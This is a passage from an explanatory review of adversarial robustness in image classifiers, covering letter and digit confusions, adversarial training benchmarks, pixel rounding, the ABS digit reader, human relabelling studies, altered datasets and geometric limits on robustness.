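| B and E | 383 | 10 |
| A and R | 591 | 33 |
| H and F | 418 | 20 |
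| L and U | 337 | 16 |
| T and F | 415 | 25 |

An untargeted attack tends to push a letter into the nearest other class, so it may turn A into R without turning R into A. For example, if A, R and K lay on a line at positions 0, 3 and 5, the closest letter to A would be R, but the closest to R would be K. Kataoka and colleagues give this explanation for the same three letters.

How often the network misreads one letter as another is a separate measure from how many steps the misreading takes. The network misread O as Q after 17.0 steps on average, but B as H after only 11.4, even though O and Q look more alike. The few Bs misread as H may have been unusual designs that were already close to the network's boundary between the two letters.

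As with character images, attacks on photographs most often make networks confuse similar classes, and the confusion sometimes runs mainly in one direction. In the one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, networks often mistook cats for dogs but rarely for cars. Most pairs of classes were about equally easy to confuse in both directions, with some exceptions. On the original test images, for example, networks often mistook ships for airplanes but seldom mistook airplanes for ships.

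Part of the pattern may come from the network rather than the images. On the Kaggle images, the exceptions differed among the three networks that Su and colleagues attacked. Kataoka and colleagues attacked only one network, so it is unclear whether others would also misread B as E far more often than E as B.

The type of attack also affects which characters are confused. Tamura and colleagues found that 2s tended to become 7s when they moved the points of a pen stroke with gradient attacks, but 4s when they deleted and inserted points. The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to change with these edits, and 6, 8 and 9 were the easiest. A table of confusions therefore describes a particular combination of characters, network and attack. A designer who makes two letters more distinct to counter one attack may leave another pair vulnerable to a different attack.

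## Networks trained to resist attack, and the judgement of human readers

Most of the networks in the previous sections had no defence. Adversarial training has helped digit readers far more than photograph classifiers. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 had a robust accuracy of 89.3 per cent on MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and 45.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. On unaltered images, they reached 98.8 and 87.3 per cent.

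These figures depend on the strength of the attack. One run of 40 steps left the digit network with a robust accuracy of 93.2 per cent, and 20 runs of 100 steps from different starting points lowered this to 89.3 per cent. The attack used in training matters even more. A CIFAR-10 network trained against the fast gradient sign method classified 95.1 per cent of images correctly under that attack and none under an iterated one. The single-step attack makes such a limited set of changes that a network can learn to resist only those. When the smallest digit networks were trained against iterated attacks, they gave the same answer for every image.

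### Results since 2017

Researchers now usually compare defended photograph classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores each network with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used a very large convolutional network and 500 million training images, most of them from an image generator. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then raised the score to 75.28 per cent, the current record, by adding a step to the trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their averages. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the same step raised the RobustBench record from 59.56 to 62.12 per cent.

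*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust of 98 networks on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 93.6 per cent, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Across 30 robust ImageNet classifiers, clean accuracy averages 73.1 per cent, about 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks with the same architectures. None of the four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel analysed covers characters, so there is no equivalent current record for digits. Robust accuracy on small photographs has risen by about 30 points since 2017 but remains below the 2017 figure for digits, even though the perturbations allowed on photographs are only about a tenth as large.

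### Rounding two pixels

Binarisation removes most small changes to MNIST's near-black and near-white pixels, which may explain much of this gap. The following example applies the full customary budget to two pixels from a digit and two from a photograph, then rounds each at 0.5:

| Pixel | Original value | Value after attack | Rounded before | Rounded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, stroke | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
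| Digit, background | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph, light grey | 0.52 | 0.489 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph, dark grey | 0.48 | 0.511 | 0 | 1 |

When pixels are rounded to black or white, an attacker can flip many more of them in a photograph than in an MNIST digit. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and few MNIST pixels lie in that range. With a budget of 8/255, the range for a photograph is only about 0.47 to 0.53, but if the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture were spread evenly, about 190 would fall inside it. Rounding would turn each of those small changes into a full change from black to white, and in Croce and Hein's tests two fully changed pixels were enough to fool an ordinary classifier on the median photograph.

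Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested rounding without adversarial training. An ordinary convolutional network had a robust accuracy of 0 per cent at a budget of 0.3, while a similar network that rounded its inputs reached 64 per cent. The adversarially trained network reached 88 per cent, but the median L∞ distance needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for the rounding network. Rounding therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the 2017 result on digits.

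The 64 per cent figure may be too high, because rounding removes the gradients that gradient attacks need. Schott and colleagues worked around this by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent and by adding attacks that need no gradients. A better attack on the grey edge pixels might still lower the figure.

### What the first layer had learned

Nobody had told the adversarially trained network to apply a threshold, but Mądry and colleagues found that it had learned to do so. Its first layer had 32 filters, of which only three were in use, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge or a stroke, since it looks at one pixel at a time. It computes

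max(0, αx − β),

where x is the pixel value and α and β are constants. The network thus turned each digit into three copies with different thresholds. A second network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, had learned the same kind of filter.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a background pixel gives 0 both before and after an attacker raises it from 0 to 0.3. Lowering a stroke pixel from 1 to 0.7, however, changes the output from 0.6 to 0.3. Such a filter therefore protects the background but lets through changes to the strokes, which later layers must handle. The final layer had also changed and had a built-in bias towards some digits. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network had become less likely to predict digits that are easy to attack.

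They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but an iterated gradient attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Rounding may have achieved its higher figure of 64 per cent because full rounding also removes small changes to strokes and blocks the gradient. The hand-built networks show at least that copying the visible filters does not reproduce what the rest of the network learned.

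### The same network under other distances

To test the network against L2 and L0 attacks, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on it and several other digit readers, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The table gives robust accuracy at a fixed budget, with the median distance in brackets. Every network had a clean accuracy of at least 98.5 per cent. The last two rows are for a new design, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS).

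| Digit reader | L∞, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Network with rounding | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Adversarially trained at L∞ 0.3 | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| ABS with rounding | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Fooling the adversarially trained network took a median of 4 changed pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. One possible reason is that the adversarially trained network had single-pixel filters and larger weights than usual in its second layer. A filter that covers a whole patch can dilute a changed pixel among its neighbours, but a single-pixel filter passes the change on undiluted.

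The designers' own tests, which used a gradient attack, put the median L2 distance needed to fool the network at more than 5. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, brought the median down to 1.4. The thresholds probably weakened the gradient attack, since the gradient is zero at any pixel below all three of them. Even a model that simply looks up the most similar training image did slightly better than the network, with a median of 1.5 and a robust accuracy of 53 per cent.

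The ranking also depends on the budget. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network beats ABS with rounding by 11 points. At 0.35, it would do clearly worse than ABS with rounding, because its accuracy drops sharply just beyond the budget used in training.

### One generator for each digit

ABS does not learn boundaries between digits. Schott and colleagues trained ten separate generative models, one on the 0s, one on the 1s and so on. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images of its digit from a short list of numbers, z. To read an image x, the system asks how well each generator can reproduce it. The score for digit c is roughly

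the maximum over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ],

where G_c(z) is the image that generator c makes from z, ‖·‖ is the L2 distance and σ is a constant. The penalty grows as z becomes less typical of the digit. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random lists, takes the best, and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The digit with the highest score is the answer.

This design limits how much a small change can alter the scores. If the correct generator's best image lies at a distance d from the original, a change of L2 length ε can lower the correct score by at most (dε + ε²/2)/σ². A wrong digit's score can rise only as the image moves closer to something that digit's generator can draw. Many successful attacks on ABS therefore produced images that looked like a mixture of two digits, whereas the changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little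 sense to people.

ABS also replaces the ordinary softmax. It computes the confidence of digit c as

(exp(αs_c) + η) / (the sum of exp(αs) + η over all ten digits),

where s_c is the score and α and η are constants. Suppose an image of static gives exp(αs) = 10⁻⁶ for one digit and 10⁻⁹ for each of the others. Softmax would give the first digit a confidence of 0.99, although no generator can reproduce the image. With η = 0.001, every digit has a confidence of about 0.1.

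The results in the table also support the thresholding explanation. Without rounding, ABS had a robust accuracy of only 8 per cent at an L∞ budget of 0.3, although it was the strongest design in L2 distance. With rounding, it reached 77 per cent but lost half its robust accuracy in L2. Rounding lets an attacker flip a pixel completely by pushing it just past the threshold, which requires at most about half the distance of a full change.

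The weakness of ABS is its need for a good generator for every class. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of just 54 per cent, and the search becomes slow with many classes. Ten handwritten digits suit it unusually well. The robustness figures are also upper bounds, because gradients are hard to compute through the search. Schott and colleagues designed an attack specifically for ABS, but on an ordinary digit network their few-pixel attack needed slightly more pixels than CornerSearch, a newer attack. A later and more damaging test changed the digit that people saw, without trying to change ABS's answer.

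### Confidence in unrecognisable images

Adversarial training did not stop the digit-reading network from confidently classifying unrecognisable images as digits. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network gave some digit a confidence of 0.9. This worked on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. Their analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS) did not give that confidence to images far from real digits.

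The problem persists in photograph classifiers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected many noise-based images to which a network gave one class a confidence above 0.9. They then measured in how many independent directions the images varied, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Here D is the number of values in an image and each λ is the variance along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is equal in every direction. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10. The images that an undefended network confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072.

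Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks accepted a far larger range of images than people would. Robust networks typically give real photographs a confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7, so some meaningless images score higher than real ones. Starting from noise helps keep the collected images varied, but the network still accepted all of them with high confidence, so the region it assigns to a class must extend in all those directions.

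### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

A change to an image can also alter what people read without changing the network's output. Suppose someone takes a 1 and adds the missing strokes of a 4 in grey, at a brightness of 0.45. People see a faint 4 next to a bright line, but a network that rounds each pixel at 0.5 receives the same image as before and still classifies it as a 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show such a pair, a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network's output stays the same when it should change.

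The same five researchers extended this work a year later. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images without using any of the networks they planned to test. For a limit on the number of changed pixels, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
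2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images slightly, and find the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into connected patches.
4. Copy different combinations of patches onto the 8, and use a generative model to select the result that looks most like a real digit.

The last two steps removed unnecessary changes and halved the number of altered pixels. Turning an 8 into a 3, for instance, may require only erasing the strokes that close its loops. Successful images differed from the originals by a median of 25 pixels. For an L∞ limit, a simpler method moved every pixel's value towards that of the same pixel in a suitable image of another digit, as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

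Forty people then read 100 digits each. Half were unaltered, and the rest came at random from the altered sets. All forty readers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two. For the altered digits, the reported share that people read as a new digit was:

| Change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels | 55% | not reported |
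| L∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say that they counted a success only if at least 70 per cent of readers agreed on the same new digit, but their figures do not quite fit that rule. For the pixel changes, they report 55 successes, 34 images that kept their old label and 18 without a consensus, which makes 107 out of 100. The 2019 version gives 48 successes instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, and 14 instead of 21 for an L∞ budget of 0.3. The higher figures probably count the images for which a new digit was merely the most common answer.

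They then compared each network's answers with the readers' new labels, using only the images that people had relabelled:

| Digit reader | L0 | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained at L2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |

On unaltered digits, all five models agreed with people 99 per cent of the time. On the altered ones, every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. However, the groups of images are small, and the 33 per cent appears to be 7 images out of 21. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 version agreed with people on 54 per cent of the pixel changes and on none of the L∞ changes at 0.3, and several defended models did no worse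 than that.

Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that differed only in the budget used for adversarial training. As that budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks' agreement with people fell, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. The L0 results need more caution because 25 pixels is about twice the limit of 12 that Schott and colleagues used. It is still well below the 36 pixels that the median attack on ABS with rounding required.

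Mathematical guarantees do not solve this problem. One defence from 2019 came with a proof that the network would still label at least 87 per cent of test digits correctly, as judged by their original labels, after any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically at that budget, the network gave the original label to 96 per cent, but its labels matched people's on only 63 per cent. On the 50 made by hand, they matched on 12 per cent. People had kept the original label on the same shares of images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even though a change of 0.4 often alters which label is right.

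Relabelling by people affects how to interpret the 89.3 per cent score for digits. A reader that always agreed with people would fail the standard test on every image that people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, it could score at most about 79 per cent on the automatically altered digits, or 86 per cent by the stricter count, though with only 100 images these limits are uncertain by seven or eight points. At 0.4, it could score at most about 12 per cent on the hand-made digits, so a score of 87 per cent cannot mean that a network reads as people do.

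### Why training permits it

A network can learn to ignore large changes only if doing so does not conflict with its training labels. If the data contained a 3 and an 8 within the perturbation budget of each other, the network could not label both correctly and also give the same answer for every image between them. MNIST contains few such pairs because its digits are centred, upright and almost black and white, and it has none of the faint or partly erased digits from the human study.

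Networks can also rely on shortcuts that hold in the dataset but not in handwriting generally. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, though people would not read a digit that way. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.4 can do little to change that number. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits, networks trained to resist large-budget attacks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did.

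### Photographs at their usual budgets

The gap between the change that fools a network and the change that alters what people see seems to be larger for photographs than for digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 distance of 19. That is about twenty times the average distance Carlini and Wagner needed to make an undefended ImageNet classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. On digits, changing 25 pixels alters what people read and has an L2 distance of at most about 5, less than three times Carlini and Wagner's average of 1.76 for digits. The pineapple was only one example, and a smaller change might also have altered what people see in the photograph.

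Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and another study in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. These changes are three to four times the usual limits.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it also misclassified without the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify pictures, labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then labelled the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images.

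The team called an image valid if at least two of the four readers gave the original label, or if one reader did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, about 7 per cent of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most readers made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced something resembling another class.

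Labels can therefore also change at the perturbation budgets used for photographs. In this study, the attack changed the network's answer and people sometimes agreed with the new one, whereas in the digit studies people changed their reading and robust networks kept their answer. An attack designed to change people's labels without changing the network's answer might succeed on more than 7 per cent of images, because the readers never saw the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. The readers were also few, and they knew what the study was about.

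If people had classified all of those 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.5 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit for networks by a different route. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. However large N and D become, the loss cannot fall below E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. By their estimate, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The agreement between the two limits is suggestive, but one of them is a long extrapolation and the other depends on three readers.

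On this evidence, the best CIFAR-10 network is still about 15 points behind people, but the best digit readers are more stable than people at large budgets. Greater robustness does not necessarily make networks categorize images more as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion by comparing human judgement with robust ImageNet classifiers, four of them adversarially trained at 4/255 and 17 more from RobustBench.

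### The case for distance budgets

Jacobsen and colleagues still call robustness within distance limits "a useful benchmark task". A program can check an L∞ limit instantly, without human readers, and apply the same limit to every network. If the limit is small enough that people's labels stay the same, a network that changes its answer within it has made a mistake.

A perfect replacement is also unlikely, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that designing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They argue that if a distance always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

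A practical response is to choose budgets more carefully and check the images. No single L∞ budget suits all digits, because turning a 1 into a 7 takes a smaller alteration than most other changes of digit. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent, so the gap hardly changes. The same check would matter more for digits at a budget of 0.3, because it would remove images on which robust networks are now marked correct for an answer that people consider wrong.

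## Altered datasets and mathematical bounds

Digits and photographs differ in their pixel values, their size and what the network has to recognise. Any of these differences could explain why adversarial training works so much better on digits, and comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 cannot show which, because the two datasets differ in all three. One way to separate them is to alter the images in a single dataset but keep the labels, so that a network learns the same classes from different pixels. Another is to prove a limit on how robust any classifier could be, given how the images are distributed.

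### Smoothed digits and saturated photographs

Ding and colleagues altered digit images to be less binary and photographs to be more binary. To smooth a digit, they averaged the pixels in an s-by-s square around each pixel and kept the brighter of the average and the original value. The strokes stay white but gain grey edges, which widen as s grows.

Saturation pushes the values in a photograph towards black or white. A value x between 0 and 1 becomes

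sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2,

where p is the saturation level. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels increase the contrast, and an infinite level binarises the image. A light grey of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.72 at level 4, 0.83 at level 8 and 1 at infinity. Levels below 2 pull values towards middle grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1.

Two networks were trained on each version of a dataset, one in the ordinary way and one by adversarial training, and both were tested on that same version. The L∞ budgets were the usual 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

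| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
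| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing barely affected an ordinary network's accuracy on the digits, but robust accuracy was 15 points lower on the most heavily smoothed digits than on the binarised ones. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 43.2 to 79.7 per cent, while clean accuracy under adversarial training fell only from 85.4 to 80.0 per cent. Most of the gain came by level 8, where an ordinary network still classified 93.3 per cent of the pictures correctly, so they had lost little of the information needed to classify them. Under attack, the adversarially trained network kept its original answer, right or wrong, on 99.2 per cent of the fully binarised photographs, compared with 43.6 per cent of the unaltered ones.

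Pixel values alone can therefore make a large difference to robustness. They may not explain the whole gap, because even the most smoothed digits were far more robust than ordinary photographs, despite an attack budget about ten times as large. But the pixel values of these digits never resembled those of a photograph, because smoothing keeps the brighter value at each pixel, which left the strokes white and probably left large areas of the background black.

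Brightness also affects measured robustness. Ding and colleagues raised every CIFAR-10 pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as photo software does to adjust exposure. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same, but robust accuracy varied widely. The same defence could therefore appear more robust on one set of photographs than on a similar set taken with different camera settings.

### Why saturation is not a defence

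In these experiments, the attacker changes an image that is already saturated. An attacker who can alter the photograph before it is saturated has a much easier task, because saturation magnifies small differences around middle grey. Lowering a pixel from 0.51 to 0.48 is within the usual budget, but saturation at level 8 turns those values into 0.69 and 0.28.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a defence that rounds each pixel to one of a few allowed values after the attacker has changed the image. Their attack used the real rounding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute gradients. Rounding to two values made MNIST networks much more robust. It worked less well on Fashion-MNIST, even with a smaller attack budget (0.1 instead of 0.3), and brought no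 substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or photographs of traffic signs. Choosing the allowed values to suit each dataset did not solve the problem.

Their explanation is that a photograph, unlike an MNIST digit, needs many allowed pixel values to remain recognisable. These values must lie close together, so a small change can push a pixel from one to the next.

### Clothing and its outlines

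Ding and colleagues trained networks on two versions of a harder task, classifying the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. One version used the original pictures, and the other used the output of an edge detector, which left only outlines on a plain background.

| | Clothing | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
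| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

The outlines were harder to classify but much easier to defend. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the full pictures and only 1.1 on the outlines. A dataset can therefore be harder than MNIST and still allow high robustness, which is evidence against the idea that digits are robust merely because they are easy to tell apart. However, this comparison is less controlled than the one with saturated photographs, because edge detection also removes shading and texture that an attacker might have manipulated.

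A network's robustness can depend on its task even when the images stay the same. In an example adapted from Ding and colleagues, every image consists of 784 random grey values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One classifier decides whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, and another decides whether the average of all the pixels is. Perfect accuracy is possible on both tasks. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can fool the first classifier only if the first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20 per cent of images. But the average of 784 random values is rarely more than 0.03 from 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. By Ding and colleagues' formula, at least 96.8 per cent of images are vulnerable in the second task.

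Researchers have also altered datasets by changing which patterns predict the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes earlier work that sorted the useful patterns in images into robust ones, which survive small perturbations, and non-robust ones, which do not. Networks trained in the ordinary way became noticeably more robust only when their training images were rebuilt to contain the robust patterns. Robustness therefore depends on more than how close the pixels are to black or white.

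### Room for change and distance between classes

An attacker can change pixels with values near 0 or 1 less than other pixels. A middle-grey pixel can become lighter or darker by the full budget, but a black pixel can only become lighter and a white one only darker, which halves the range. These reductions multiply across the pixels of an image. The averages that Ding and colleagues report imply that binarising a CIFAR-10 picture shrinks the volume of permitted changes by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸.

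To test whether a lack of room to change pixels explained the extra robustness, they let the attack push pixels beyond black and white, which gave it the same room on every version. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7 to 79.4 per cent on binarised photographs and from 98.1 to 96.1 per cent on binarised digits. Both figures should have fallen much further if the lack of room had protected these images.

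Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart, and robust accuracy tended to rise with that distance. Ding and colleagues tested whether distance explained the differences in robustness by reducing the contrast of original and binarised digits until their classes were as close together as those of smoothed digits. At a matched distance of 6.85, robustness was 89.6 per cent for the smoothed digits, 94.9 for the original digits with reduced contrast and 98.5 for the binarised ones. Distance between classes therefore cannot fully explain the differences either.

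The result for binarised digits makes sense if the network applies a threshold to each pixel. After the reduction in contrast, their black pixels are at 0.105 and their white pixels at 0.895. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move these to 0.405 and 0.595, so a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. The grey edges of smoothed digits have no such gap. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation and said they had no definitive answer.

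### A limit for classes that are spread out

Some limits on robustness apply to every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) derived one in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* by treating an image with n values, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides this cube into one region per class. With more than two classes, at least one region fills no more than half the cube, and usually most do.

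Suppose the region for "7" fills at most half the cube, so that everything outside it fills at least half. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that large. The share of the cube at an L2 distance of more than ε from the set is at most

exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The original theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, an error that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects. The share is at most 0.7 per cent for ε = 1 and less than one in three million for ε = 2.

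Only 7s in this small remaining part of the cube are safe from an attack with budget ε. How many there can be depends on how tightly the 7s cluster. Let U be the highest density of the class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly through the whole cube. The share of 7s that the classifier either misreads already or can be made to misread is then at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread widely, U is small and nearly all its images must lie near another class's region. A tightly clustered class can have a U so large that the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

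Ding and colleagues worked out an example with ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube, with images spread evenly and a classifier that makes no mistakes without an attack. They used a sharper version of the same geometry:

1. The nine other classes fill 0.9 of the cube. The points within ε of them fill at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε√(2π)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.
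2. With ε = 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or about 0.994.
3. At most 0.56 per cent of the cube is therefore safe. Even if all of it belongs to the class under attack, that is only 5.6 per cent of the class's tenth.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to attack about 94 per cent of the images. This is a small change, since two random points in a 784-dimensional unit cube are typically about 11.4 apart.

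Ding and colleagues trained a convolutional network on binarised MNIST with a method that also proves an upper limit on the error an attack can cause. Without an attack, the network misread 2.35 per cent of the test digits, and they could prove that no attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 would raise the error above 3.00 per cent. On the original MNIST digits, the same method could prove only that the error would not exceed 37.70 per cent, though the true error may be lower because such proofs are often loose.

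The 94 per cent and 3.00 per cent figures use different distances and budgets, so they do not directly contradict each other. The two results can be compared at an L2 budget of 0.3. A change within that budget cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so the proof for binarised digits applies, and at most 3.00 per cent of the binarised test digits are attackable. The formula for evenly spread images implies that at least 79 per cent of them are attackable at the same budget.

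Digits violate the assumption that images spread evenly through the cube. Binarised digits lie only at its corners, where they take up no volume, so U is infinite. Adding a little noise to every pixel would make U finite but still enormous. If a class filled a smaller cube with sides of 0.1 in 784 dimensions, U would be 10⁷⁸⁴, and Shafahi and colleagues' formula would guarantee attacks only for an ε of about 24 or more, when the diagonal of the entire cube is 28.

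Ding and colleagues also considered images spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture. An L2 budget of 0.09 is enough to attack at least 97 per cent of these images. They suggest that photographs resemble the ball more than the cube, which might partly explain why photographs are more fragile than digits. But the ball is much smaller than the cube. Its budget is about 6 per cent of the typical distance between two random points in it, compared with 2 per cent for a cube with the same number of dimensions, so the smaller budget does not show that the ball is more fragile in proportion to its size.

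### Image size and image complexity

ImageNet photographs have far more pixel values than MNIST digit images, and their size is often blamed for their classifiers' vulnerability to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging MNIST images without adding detail, replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels.

They proved that enlarging the digits only multiplies the limit on robustness by b. Any classifier for small digits can read enlarged ones by first averaging each block, and any classifier for enlarged digits can read small ones by first copying each pixel. If no classifier can withstand an L2 change of ε on the original digits, then none can withstand a change of bε on the enlarged ones, and the converse also holds.

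Only the adversarially trained networks behaved as this result would suggest. The L2 distance needed to fool them doubled from 28×28 to 56×56 pixels and doubled again at 112×112. With ordinary training, networks for larger digits were much easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that this extra fragility came from weaknesses in training, not from image size.

They then compared 56×56 digits, which have 3,136 values each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The photographs were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so neither image size nor the number of classes can explain the gap.

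Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness between digits and photographs to complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit usually have similar values, and digits of one class resemble each other, so the class occupies a small part of the cube and U is large. Photographs of one class vary more, which should make U smaller and the limit on robustness stricter. This is plausible, but they did not measure U for either dataset, and digits and photographs also differ in their pixel values and in the objects to be recognised. Classifiers are much more robust on Ding and colleagues' saturated photographs, which keep the same objects and nearly the same image size, so subject matter cannot account for all of the fragility on ordinary photographs.

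*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* argues that the enlarged digits are too simple to show how image size affects vulnerability. Its experiments used real pictures of food and vegetable seeds and AI-generated scenes, each reduced to several sizes. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed for 90 per cent of attacks to succeed fell about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated ones, even for the most robust network at each size.

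Measured by total L2 distance, the larger pictures needed changes about 2.7 and 1.3 times as large as the smaller ones. If the pictures had been enlarged by copying pixels, the factor would have been 6.25. Size can therefore matter for real pictures, perhaps because a larger version contains fine detail that an attacker can exploit. The paper does not settle whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

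The same work checked whether Shafahi and colleagues' bound applies to photographs. For each class, it added many rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies of the images, then measured the volume of the smallest box that held them all. The volume was e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. Even with the smaller λ, the bound would guarantee attacks only if they could change a typical value by about half the range from black to white. Actual attacks needed changes of about a hundredth of that range or less, so the bound does not explain why the photographs were fragile.

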